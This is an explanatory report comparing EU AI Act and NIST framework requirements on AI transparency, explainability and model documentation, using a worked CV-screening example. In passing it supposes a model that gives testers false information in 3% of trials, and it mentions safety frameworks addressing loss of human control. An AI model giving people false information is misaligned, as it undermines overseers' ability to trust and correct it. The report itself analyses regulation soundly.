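# Transparency and explainability requirements for AI in the EU AI Act and the NIST framework

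## What do transparency and explanation mean, and what does NIST ask for?

Many AI systems produce outputs that nobody, not even their builders, can trace to reasons a person could follow. This is called opacity, and such a system is usually called a black box. Opacity arises because a training process, rather than an engineer writing rules by hand, determines how a modern AI system behaves. The process adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs fit the data, and people cannot read those settings as reasons. Regulators care because such systems help decide who gets a loan, how a patient is diagnosed and how long a convicted person goes to jail. Without knowing what a decision was based on, someone who loses out can hardly contest it, and an inspector can hardly tell whether the system is biased or dangerous.

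### A law and a voluntary framework

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, and authorities can fine those who break it. The American counterpart in this report, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is guidance. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal measurement agency. It wrote the framework under a 2020 act of Congress for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector, with no penalty for ignoring it. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk. It advises organisations to follow the laws and sector rules that already apply to them and, where there are none, to set a reasonable risk tolerance themselves.

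Duties under the Act depend on a company's role and on the kind of system. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. For example, a software firm that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and a bank that uses it to score customers is a deployer.

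A *high-risk system* must meet the Act's strictest product requirements. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as credit scoring, and others because they are part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a lift. A *general-purpose model*, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. A *systemic-risk model* is a general-purpose model whose capabilities trigger additional duties of evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting. The Act treats models and systems separately, so one company may be responsible for a language model and another for the hiring tool it built on that model.

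The Act's list of definitions does not include transparency. The Act comes closest to defining it in Recital 27, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties. Recital 27 describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", while making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, telling deployers what the system can and cannot do, and telling affected people about their rights. Explainability is therefore only one part of transparency, and the recital does not specify how much is "appropriate". The binding duties are mainly in Article 13, for high-risk systems, and in separate documentation rules for general-purpose models.

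### What happened, how, and why

American usage is different. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as three distinct characteristics that support one another. Transparency concerns "what happened" in the system. Explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and involves representing its underlying mechanisms. Interpretability concerns "why", or what the output means to the user given the system's purpose.

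Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan. Transparency means she can find out that an AI system scored her application, which records it used, that her score missed the bank's cut-off and that no employee looked at the result. Explainability means someone can describe how the system works: the model estimates the probability of default from forty facts about income, debts and past payments, and the system refuses anyone above eight percent. Interpretability means she learns the meaning of her result: the bank thinks she is too likely to default, mostly because she missed two payments last year.

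The distinction between "how" and "why" is not very firm, and many researchers would call the remark about the missed payments an explanation. The difference between NIST's definition of transparency and Recital 27's matters more. Recital 27 treats explainability as part of transparency, whereas a system could be transparent in NIST's sense without offering any explanation. Recital 27 also includes making people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, while NIST measures transparency by how much information is available to them, whether or not they know they are interacting with one.

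NIST cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has those qualities. It lists "inscrutability" among the obstacles to measuring risk and attributes it to limited explainability, missing documentation or uncertainty inherent in the system. A company can fix only the second of these causes by documenting more. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

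### What MEASURE 2.9 asks an organisation to do

The core of the framework is a long list of outcomes under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Explanation has its own item, MEASURE 2.9. An organisation that follows it explains, validates and documents its model, and interprets the system's output within the context already identified under Map, "to inform responsible use and governance". The item is one sentence long and does not specify who should receive the explanation or how good it has to be.

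The Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, gives more detail. It suggests that organisations choose models people can read directly, such as decision trees or rule-based models, where possible. It also suggests that they record the type of model, the training data, the proposed uses and the thresholds at which a score becomes a decision, and report error rates for different demographic groups. Before deployment, they should test explanations with users and people the system may affect, to check whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. NIST warns that explanations may not summarise complex systems accurately, so it advises testing them for fidelity, consistency, robustness and resistance to manipulation. It sets no pass mark for any of these, so two organisations could both follow MEASURE 2.9 in good faith and produce explanations of very different quality.

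Under MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, an organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly outside its knowledge limits. NIST does not treat an explanation under MEASURE 2.9 as a substitute for this demonstration.

### Four principles for a good explanation

NIST had addressed the question of quality sixteen months before the framework came out. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report with the number NISTIR 8312, set out what an explainable system should do. They accept that some AI systems need no explanations. For the rest they propose:

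- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience understands the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only where its designers meant it to, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

"Explanation" here covers both the reasons for a single output and information about the process behind the system, including its design and the data that went into it. A model card, a fact sheet that a developer writes about a model in advance, counts as an explanation under this definition even though it cannot include any information about the applicant who lost her loan.

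The report illustrates knowledge limits with a system that classifies birds by species and declines to answer in two cases where a classifier without such limits would name a species. The first is an image of an apple, which is outside the system's domain. The system replies that it found no bird in the image and so cannot answer, which is both an output and an explanation. The second is a blurred photograph of a real bird. This input is within the domain, but the system's confidence in its best guess falls below an internal threshold, so it reports that there is a bird but the image is too poor to identify it.

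An explanation can satisfy both the explanation principle and the meaningful principle and still be false. Suppose the credit-scoring system rejects an applicant because of her postcode but gives the reason as "income too low". She has a reason she understands, but she may respond by looking for a better-paid job, which will not help her. Phillips and colleagues add explanation accuracy to rule this out. They distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct. The bank's system can be right that she would have defaulted and still give a false reason, or it can misjudge her and report its actual reasons accurately.

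A more accurate explanation can be harder to understand, though. A full account of how forty inputs combine would satisfy a specialist but confuse nearly everyone else. Phillips and colleagues contrast this with the US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which might score badly on accuracy because it omits why the warning was issued, but suits its purpose because everybody understands it immediately. They conclude that the audience and purpose should determine how much detail an accurate explanation needs. This works for tornado warnings, but it is harder for a regulator to apply, who may be unable to tell a simplification that helps a lay reader from an omission that misleads one.

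Researchers disagree about how much an explanation must reveal. Wachter and colleagues, whom the NIST report discusses, consider counterfactual explanations sufficient. These describe a small change that would have altered the decision, such as "the bank would have lent to you if your income had been €4,000 higher." They give the applicant something to act on, and they protect the company's intellectual property because they need not reveal the system's inner workings. Weller, another of the report's sources, wants explanations to convey a true understanding without hiding important details, though he concedes that this kind of faithfulness is hard to define precisely.

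How much checking an explanation needs depends partly on where it comes from. A small decision tree is its own explanation, since a person can follow an application down the branches to the decision. For a black box, developers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model exists. LIME, a widely used method, works only from the model's inputs and outputs. To explain a single decision, it runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and identifies which features counted most for similar inputs. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the system it describes, so whether the two match is an open question each time.

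Some researchers hold that making a model interpretable makes its decisions worse. Rudin disputes this, and argues that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless they can show that no interpretable model does as well. The Playbook's preference for interpretable models is closer to her position, though it applies only "when possible or available".

### How to measure an explanation

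Researchers can test whether an explanation is meaningful by asking people to predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, and predict how the output would change if the input changed. If people predict better with the explanation than without it, they have learned something about the system. Showing people more of a model does not reliably help them understand it. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, described by Phillips and colleagues, people matched the predictions of a less transparent house-price model more closely than those of a more transparent one, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them.

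Other tests measure whether explanations help people with a task. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with and without a machine's explanations, and compared their accuracy. Researchers also use satisfaction scales, on which people rate the explanation. These provide the weakest evidence, since the applicant given the false explanation "income too low" might rate it highly. Prediction tests are better at detecting false explanations, because a false account of the system tends to produce wrong guesses about it. However, someone can learn to predict a system's decisions without learning the reasons for them.

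Researchers test explanation accuracy directly on the system. For image classifiers, many explanation methods colour the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Samek and colleagues gradually deleted those pixels and measured the classification score, which should fall if the explanation is right. But the score may also fall simply because an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels and then retrained the system before measuring its accuracy, which avoids much of this problem but takes considerable computation. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations across models that differed in their training, because an explanation that stays the same when the model changes is unlikely to describe the model.

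When a post-hoc explanation takes the form of a simpler model, researchers can test it by counting how often its outputs match the original system's. Even when agreement is high, the two models can reach the same outputs for different reasons. According to the report, Lakkaraju and Bastani observe that such explanations may mislead users.

Phillips and colleagues found so little work on developing and evaluating knowledge limits that they left the subject out of their review of tests. In 2021, then, NIST's own researchers could not point to an established way of checking whether a system detects when it has reached those limits. This is awkward because the framework's safety item, written later, calls for systems to fail safely beyond them.

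### People as a baseline

Courts and hospitals also rely on human explanations, so Phillips and colleagues asked how well people meet the same four principles. They found that people's explanations of their own judgments and decisions are largely unreliable.

The evidence is worst for the accuracy of people's explanations. In studies of "choice blindness", people misremember which option they picked and then give reasons for a choice they never made. Hall and colleagues found this effect with jam and tea. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone, and some evidence suggests that they decide first and attach reasons afterwards, much as a post-hoc method does for a black-box model. The evidence on whether explanations are understood is little better. Jackson and colleagues studied how forensic scientists present evidence to juries and found most types of explanation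 misleading or easy to confuse. Having to explain a decision can also impair judgment, because much expert skill is not consciously accessible.

The findings on knowledge limits are less negative. People are poor at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts better than chance whether it is right.

A regulator who demands an accurate account of how an AI system reached a decision is therefore asking for more than a human loan officer could reliably give, though this doesn't excuse a system that gives false reasons. A person who checks an AI system's output and then explains why she agreed with it is also a weaker safeguard than she may seem.

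### Where the framework stands

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to a notice on the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. A note at the head of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That list doesn't include explainability, so it gives no particular reason to expect a change to MEASURE 2.9.

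Several websites nevertheless report a finished successor, which some call version 1.1 and others version 2.0. NIST's own pages showed neither as of early December 2026. Under the framework's numbering rule, 1.1 would be a minor revision and 2.0 a major one. NIST has promised a formal review by 2028. Some of the confusion may come from companion documents to version 1.0, since NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

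A change in terminology adds to the confusion. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST modified its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

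NIST's roadmap for version 1.0 of the framework lists guidance on explainability and interpretability, and on how to apply that guidance within the framework, among its top priorities, because NIST sees a need to connect the field more directly to risk management. The roadmap also lists guidance on trade-offs between characteristics such as accuracy and interpretability. Without this guidance, an organisation that takes up MEASURE 2.9 today has the four principles and the Playbook's suggestions to work from, and must decide for itself how accurate an explanation has to be before anyone relies on it.

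## What must the provider of a high-risk system disclose?

NIST lets each organisation decide how much to explain. The AI Act limits that choice for providers of high-risk systems, mainly through Article 13, which sets out what they must tell deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no wording changes from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act. However, the Omnibus postponed the article, so no provider has to comply with it before December 2027.

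### Article 13, paragraph by paragraph

Article 13(1) requires providers to design and build high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", so good instructions cannot make up for a system that deployers are unable to use. How much transparency is sufficient depends on the other duties of providers and deployers. Deployers, for example, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor how the system runs, so in effect the system must be transparent enough for them to do those jobs. The Act sets no numerical threshold, and a hospital may need to know much more than a recruitment agency.

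Article 13(2) requires the system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", and relevant and comprehensible to deployers. Conciseness is in tension with completeness, much as accuracy is with intelligibility in NIST's four principles. The preamble gives some guidance on this in *Recital 72*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online. Providers should consider what their target deployers need and can be expected to know, and should add examples where appropriate, for instance of uses they rule out. A bank's risk department could therefore get a more technical document than a primary school.

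Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, but it has no matching rule for the explanations a system generates for particular outputs. An authority could still challenge false explanations indirectly. If the instructions state that the screen shows the reasons for each score, and the screen often shows the wrong ones, the authority could argue that the instructions are incorrect.

Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use. Some are routine, such as the provider's contact details, the hardware the system needs and how to collect its logs. The provider must also describe any changes to the system it had planned at the original conformity assessment, and the measures for human oversight. The longest item, point (b), covers the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations.

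Parts of point (b) apply to every high-risk system. The provider must state the intended purpose, the accuracy it measured and expects, and the known circumstances that could change that accuracy. It must also describe circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, an annotated copy of the text, widen these duties. The intended purpose includes what the provider claims in its sales material, so a company cannot easily advertise a broad use and then exclude it in the manual. Foreseeable misuse includes use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, such as a recruiter who stops reading CVs and follows the system's ranking.

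Other parts of point (b) are conditional. Providers give performance figures for particular groups of people and information about the data "when appropriate". Two further items, on understanding outputs, apply "where applicable". Under (b)(iv), the provider describes the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, such as a panel listing the main reasons for a score. Under (b)(vii), the provider supplies information that deployers need to interpret the output, such as a note on what a score of 70 means, which it can easily do even if the system has no such panel.

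The article doesn't specify when either item is "applicable". Item (b)(iv) most naturally means that a provider must describe its system's explanation feature if it has one, and can otherwise skip the item. Oddly, a company that builds in explanations then takes on a duty to describe them correctly, which a competitor whose system shows only a score avoids. There is less room for exemptions under (b)(vii), because Article 13(1) requires all high-risk systems to be interpretable by their deployers and contains no exception. The most likely candidates for an exemption are systems whose output nobody reads, such as a safety component that shuts down a machine automatically.

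### An example: software that screens CVs

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use and gives hiring as a case where opacity can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a company sells CV-sorting software to employers. Its instructions for use might include the following, with all figures made up for this example.

| Required content | What the invented instructions state |
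|---|---|
| Intended purpose, (b)(i) | The system scores applications for office jobs, written in English or German. A recruiter decides whom to interview. |
| Accuracy, (b)(ii) | In a test on 10,000 past applications, the system agreed with experienced recruiters 86% of the time on whether to invite the applicant. |
| Conditions that lower accuracy, (b)(ii) | Agreement falls to 71% for CVs with a multi-column layout. |
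| Performance by group, (b)(v) | Among applicants whom the recruiters would have invited, the system recommends rejecting 24% of those with a career break of more than a year, and 12% of the rest. |
| Explanation feature, (b)(iv) | The screen lists the three features of the CV that moved the score most. A post-hoc method produces the list. |
| Meaning of the score, (b)(vii) | Scores run from 0 to 100. Recruiters invited about 70 in every 100 past applicants who scored 70. The system recommends rejection below 50. The score does not predict performance in the job. |
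| Human oversight, (d) | A recruiter reads the full CV of every applicant with a career break of more than a year, and can override any score. |

An employer could use this information to catch some wrongful rejections. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, and its recruiters would invite 200 of the applicants if they read every application. Of the 200, 50 have had a long career break. The system would recommend rejecting about 12 of these 50 and 18 of the other 150. The employer can see from the group figures that there is a problem with career breaks, and the oversight rule gives a recruiter the chance to reconsider the 12. The other 18 don't get a second look, and the employer can't identify them from the instructions.

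The employer also doesn't know why the error rate doubles for people with career breaks. The model may penalise the gap itself or something that often goes with it, such as older qualifications, and the remedy depends on which it is. The employer can't tell from the 86% whether the recruiters in the test judged applicants well. If they were prejudiced, a system that copied their prejudices would score well on this measure. The employer's applicants may also differ from the 10,000 in the provider's test.

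An applicant gets a score of 38, and the screen lists "short employment history" as the main reason. The recruiter cannot tell whether this was the main reason, because the instructions give no figure for how often the listed reasons match what the model did. Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to include one.

### What authorities, deployers and applicants receive

Some of the missing information would be in the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to prepare before putting the system on the market and to keep up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data and the test results. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. An authority inspecting the CV system could therefore ask why the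 provider thought a list of three features was enough. Article 11 does not give the employer a right to see the documentation.

Authorities can also use the system's logs. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces part of a draft European standard on logging. Under that draft, the logs should allow an authority to verify that the system was the version the provider sold and was running within its intended purpose. Logs could meet that requirement without recording why anyone got a particular score.

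Deployers receive the instructions and any oversight tools the provider has built in or recommended. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their tendency to over-trust it, and override or stop it.

The provider does not have to disclose anything to applicants, whose right to an explanation under Article 86 is against the deployer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions. The deployer must have taken a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful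 to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 does not cover Annex I products, so a patient harmed by a decision based on an AI medical device may have to rely on other laws.

In the CV example, the employer might tell a rejected applicant that the system scored her at 38, that a recruiter accepted the recommendation without reading her whole CV, and that her short employment history counted against her. The employer would get the last of these from the provider's feature list, and without that list it could say little about the main elements of the decision beyond the score. Günther and colleagues suggest that deployers could build their Article 86 explanations from material that providers supply under Article 13, so an error in that material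 could appear in the explanation the applicant receives.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, and data protection law sometimes does. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might. This is roughly the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues favour.

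The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. If the employer in the example let the system reject everyone below 50 with no human involvement, applicants could rely on the GDPR. The GDPR right looks stronger in one respect, because "actually applied" comes close to NIST's principle of explanation accuracy, whereas Article 86 requires only clear and meaningful explanations. A court might well read "meaningful" to exclude false explanations, but the text does not settle the point.

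### Does Article 13 require an explanation method?

Researchers disagree about whether a provider can meet Article 13 with a black-box system and no method for explaining its individual outputs. *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023) argues that it can, because the Act relies on documentation and human oversight and does not require explanation methods or ban black boxes. The paper discusses the draft law, so its interpretation needs checking against the final text.

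Others read the Act as requiring explainability. Günther and colleagues refer to its "explainability obligations" and describe usable explanations as one of the aims of Article 13. VDE, a German technical association, makes a weaker claim, that explainability supports transparency by making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers. This is compatible with either view, since explainability can support transparency without being compulsory.

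The required disclosure depends largely on what it means to "interpret" an output. If a recruiter can interpret an applicant's score by knowing that past recruiters invited 70 in 100 people who got it, the provider needs only good statistics and a clear manual. If interpreting the score means knowing why this applicant received it, the provider needs either an explanation method or a model simple enough to read directly.

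The wording mostly supports Panigutti and colleagues. Article 13 mentions explaining outputs only in (b)(iv), which applies "where applicable" and requires a description of a capability, whereas the unconditional duty in Article 13(1) is about interpreting. Because (b)(iv) and (b)(vii) use the two verbs separately, the lawmakers probably did not mean them as synonyms. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", which suggests that they are not compulsory. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, lists techniques for understanding a system's decisions as one kind of oversight measure, alongside others such as better user interfaces and staff training. Providers would choose among them according to the system's use and risks.

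Two arguments support reading Article 13 as requiring reasons for a system's outputs. According to Recital 72, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, which goes beyond knowing what a score means. A court could use the recital to interpret "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13(1). The second argument is practical and seems stronger. Article 13(1) requires enough transparency for deployers to use the output appropriately, and in some settings that may be impossible without reasons. A doctor who sees only "82% risk" may have no good way of deciding when to overrule the system, and the provider would struggle to show that it had met Article 13(1).

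The Act probably does not require every provider to use an explanation method, but some may need one to satisfy Article 13(1) for their particular use. A provider that does not use one should be able to point to the assessment in its technical documentation and show why deployers do not need it. Article 13 does not specify how accurate explanations must be, even when a provider needs an explanation method.

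### Dates, standards and guidelines

The Digital Omnibus delayed the requirements for Annex III systems, such as the CV software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

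European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's page on AI standards explains that authorities then have the burden of proving that a system does not comply. A document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot have this effect, according to the JRC, so a European copy of NIST's Playbook would not qualify.

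In May 2023, the Commission asked two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the standards. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Transparency has moved between parts of the draft standard prEN 18229 more than once, so older descriptions of where it is covered are unreliable. An early data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, shows logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1. In March 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), had transparency and human oversight in a new part, prEN 18229-3. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) gave each subject its own part, all under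 development: logging in prEN 18229-1, transparency in prEN 18229-2 and human oversight in prEN 18229-3.

The logging draft entered its comment stage, called the enquiry, on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. In Germany, the public enquiry on the human oversight draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from DIN, the national standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency document as having requirements and guidance for any sector, but gives no stage or date. If the transparency document's enquiry comes later than the one on logging and takes as long to lead to publication, providers of Annex III systems will have only a few months with the finished text before they must comply, and possibly less before the Commission cites it.

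CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI standards can skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. This may speed up publication, but comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. The transparency standard could therefore be published unchanged even if someone correctly objected during the enquiry that the draft was too vague about explanations.

In its brief, the JRC, the Commission's research service, hopes the transparency standard will define the information deployers need to understand how a system works, where it performs badly and what its outputs mean, so that they can oversee it and take corrective action. It also hopes the standard will set criteria for the documents providers produce. The JRC thought an international taxonomy of AI transparency might provide a foundation. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have since published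 that taxonomy and a technical specification on explainability. Providers can use both now, though neither gives them a presumption of conformity by itself.

The European Commission also planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, from May 2026, deal only with whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. Even those later guidelines could not finally settle the argument over explanation methods, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

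## What must makers of general-purpose models document, and who sees it?

Many companies build high-risk systems, such as the CV-sorting software described above, on a language model from another firm. They cannot write accurate instructions for use unless that firm tells them about the model. Article 53 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them, and to keep fuller records for the authorities. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

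### What Article 53 requires

The provider must write technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), training method, data origin, computing power used and energy consumed. The authorities must keep the documentation confidential, so customers and the public don't see it.

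Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set of information, listed in Annex XII. The maker of the CV software would learn the model's maximum input length, which uses its provider forbids and what kinds of data went into training. The provider would not have to tell it how much computing power was used or why the training method was chosen. Annex XII also has no entry for test results, even though Article 53 requires the information to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If the model handled some applicants' CVs badly, the software company could cite that phrase to demand the relevant test results, and the provider might reply that they are trade secrets.

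The third duty is to have a copyright policy. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has opted out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The policy must explain how the provider detects and respects these opt-outs. The provider doesn't have to publish the policy.

Anyone can read the fourth document, a summary of the training content, which follows a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The provider names the large public datasets it used and states whether it also used licensed, user or synthetic data. For material scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. The template doesn't ask for individual works, so a novelist can find out that a provider scraped a site carrying her book, but not whether the book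 was in the training data. By August 2026, many providers had published only cursory information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the model under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption makes some sense for the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but published parameters don't reveal where the training data came from or how the provider filtered it, so outsiders have only the summary for that information.

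### How a model comes to be classed as a systemic risk

An open-source provider loses the exemption if its model is classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is classified this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

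A common approximation for the amount of computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the result would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold.

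The threshold is based on training computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's power to designate models will probably matter more over time, as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation.

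Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and attack. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

### The Code of Practice and its form

The Act leaves open how detailed the documentation has to be. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published, is more specific. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show compliance another way. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed, though Meta declined in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

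The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the contents of Annexes XI and XII and marks who may receive each entry.

| Type of entry | For authorities and companies that build on the model | For authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model name, release date, any earlier model it modifies | |
| Model properties | Architecture, types of input and output, approximate size | Exact size, design specifications |
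| Distribution and use | Licence, acceptable uses, how to integrate the model | |
| Training process | | Stages of training, reasons for design choices |
| Data | Type, origin, methods of cleaning and filtering | How the provider obtained and selected the data, checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
| Computing power and energy | | Training time, number of operations, energy used |

Signatories keep the form up to date, retain old versions for ten years and submit it only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what it needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Companies that build on the model can ask for information beyond what they already have, and should normally get it within 14 days.

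In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to obey robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. They also promise not to circumvent paywalls, to keep their crawlers off known piracy sites and to give rights holders a way to complain.

### The framework and the model report

The safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and requires two main documents. The first is a safety and security framework, which covers the provider's general approach. The provider uses it to define levels of risk, state which level it would accept, and describe what it will do when a model reaches each level. The framework must address four risks in particular: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

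The second document, the model report, covers a single model, and the AI Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on the market. It describes the model's capabilities, its "propensities" (how it tends to behave) and how the provider intends it to behave. It includes the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see some of the behaviour behind the scores. The provider must also justify releasing the model and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

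The public may see very little of this documentation. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

### Does anything require an account of why a model behaves as it does?

Nearly all of these documents describe how a provider built a model and how the model performed in tests. One item in Annex XI comes closer to requiring reasons. The provider must give its main design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", state what the model is "designed to optimise for", and describe "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable".

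Providers can easily supply the rationale, which is their engineers' own reasons for building the model as they did, and the Code's form recommends 200 words for it. The phrase about parameters is harder to interpret. If it refers to the billions of settings inside the model, then describing their relevance would amount to explaining the model's behaviour, which no provider can yet do in full. The words "as applicable" give providers a way to avoid this. The phrase also has a narrower meaning in the Code's form, where it appears in an entry on the training process with a recommended length of 400 words. The sample answer there describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences.

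The model report covers a model's behaviour in more detail, but the provider doesn't have to explain what causes that behaviour. If a provider found that its model gave testers false information in 3% of trials, it would have to report the finding, consider the resulting risk and explain why it released the model anyway. It could do all this without knowing what in the model produced the false answers. The Code mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, but only as an example of a safety measure that a provider might use.

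A completed form would count as an explanation in NIST's broad sense, but it would contribute little to explanation accuracy because it doesn't show how the model produced any particular output.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not force a provider to show it anything. It relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its "first tool of choice". It can now also use the powers in four articles of the Act.

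Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The provider may have to give access to the model through an interface, or even to its source code. Of these powers, only evaluation lets an authority study a model's behaviour without relying on the provider's description.

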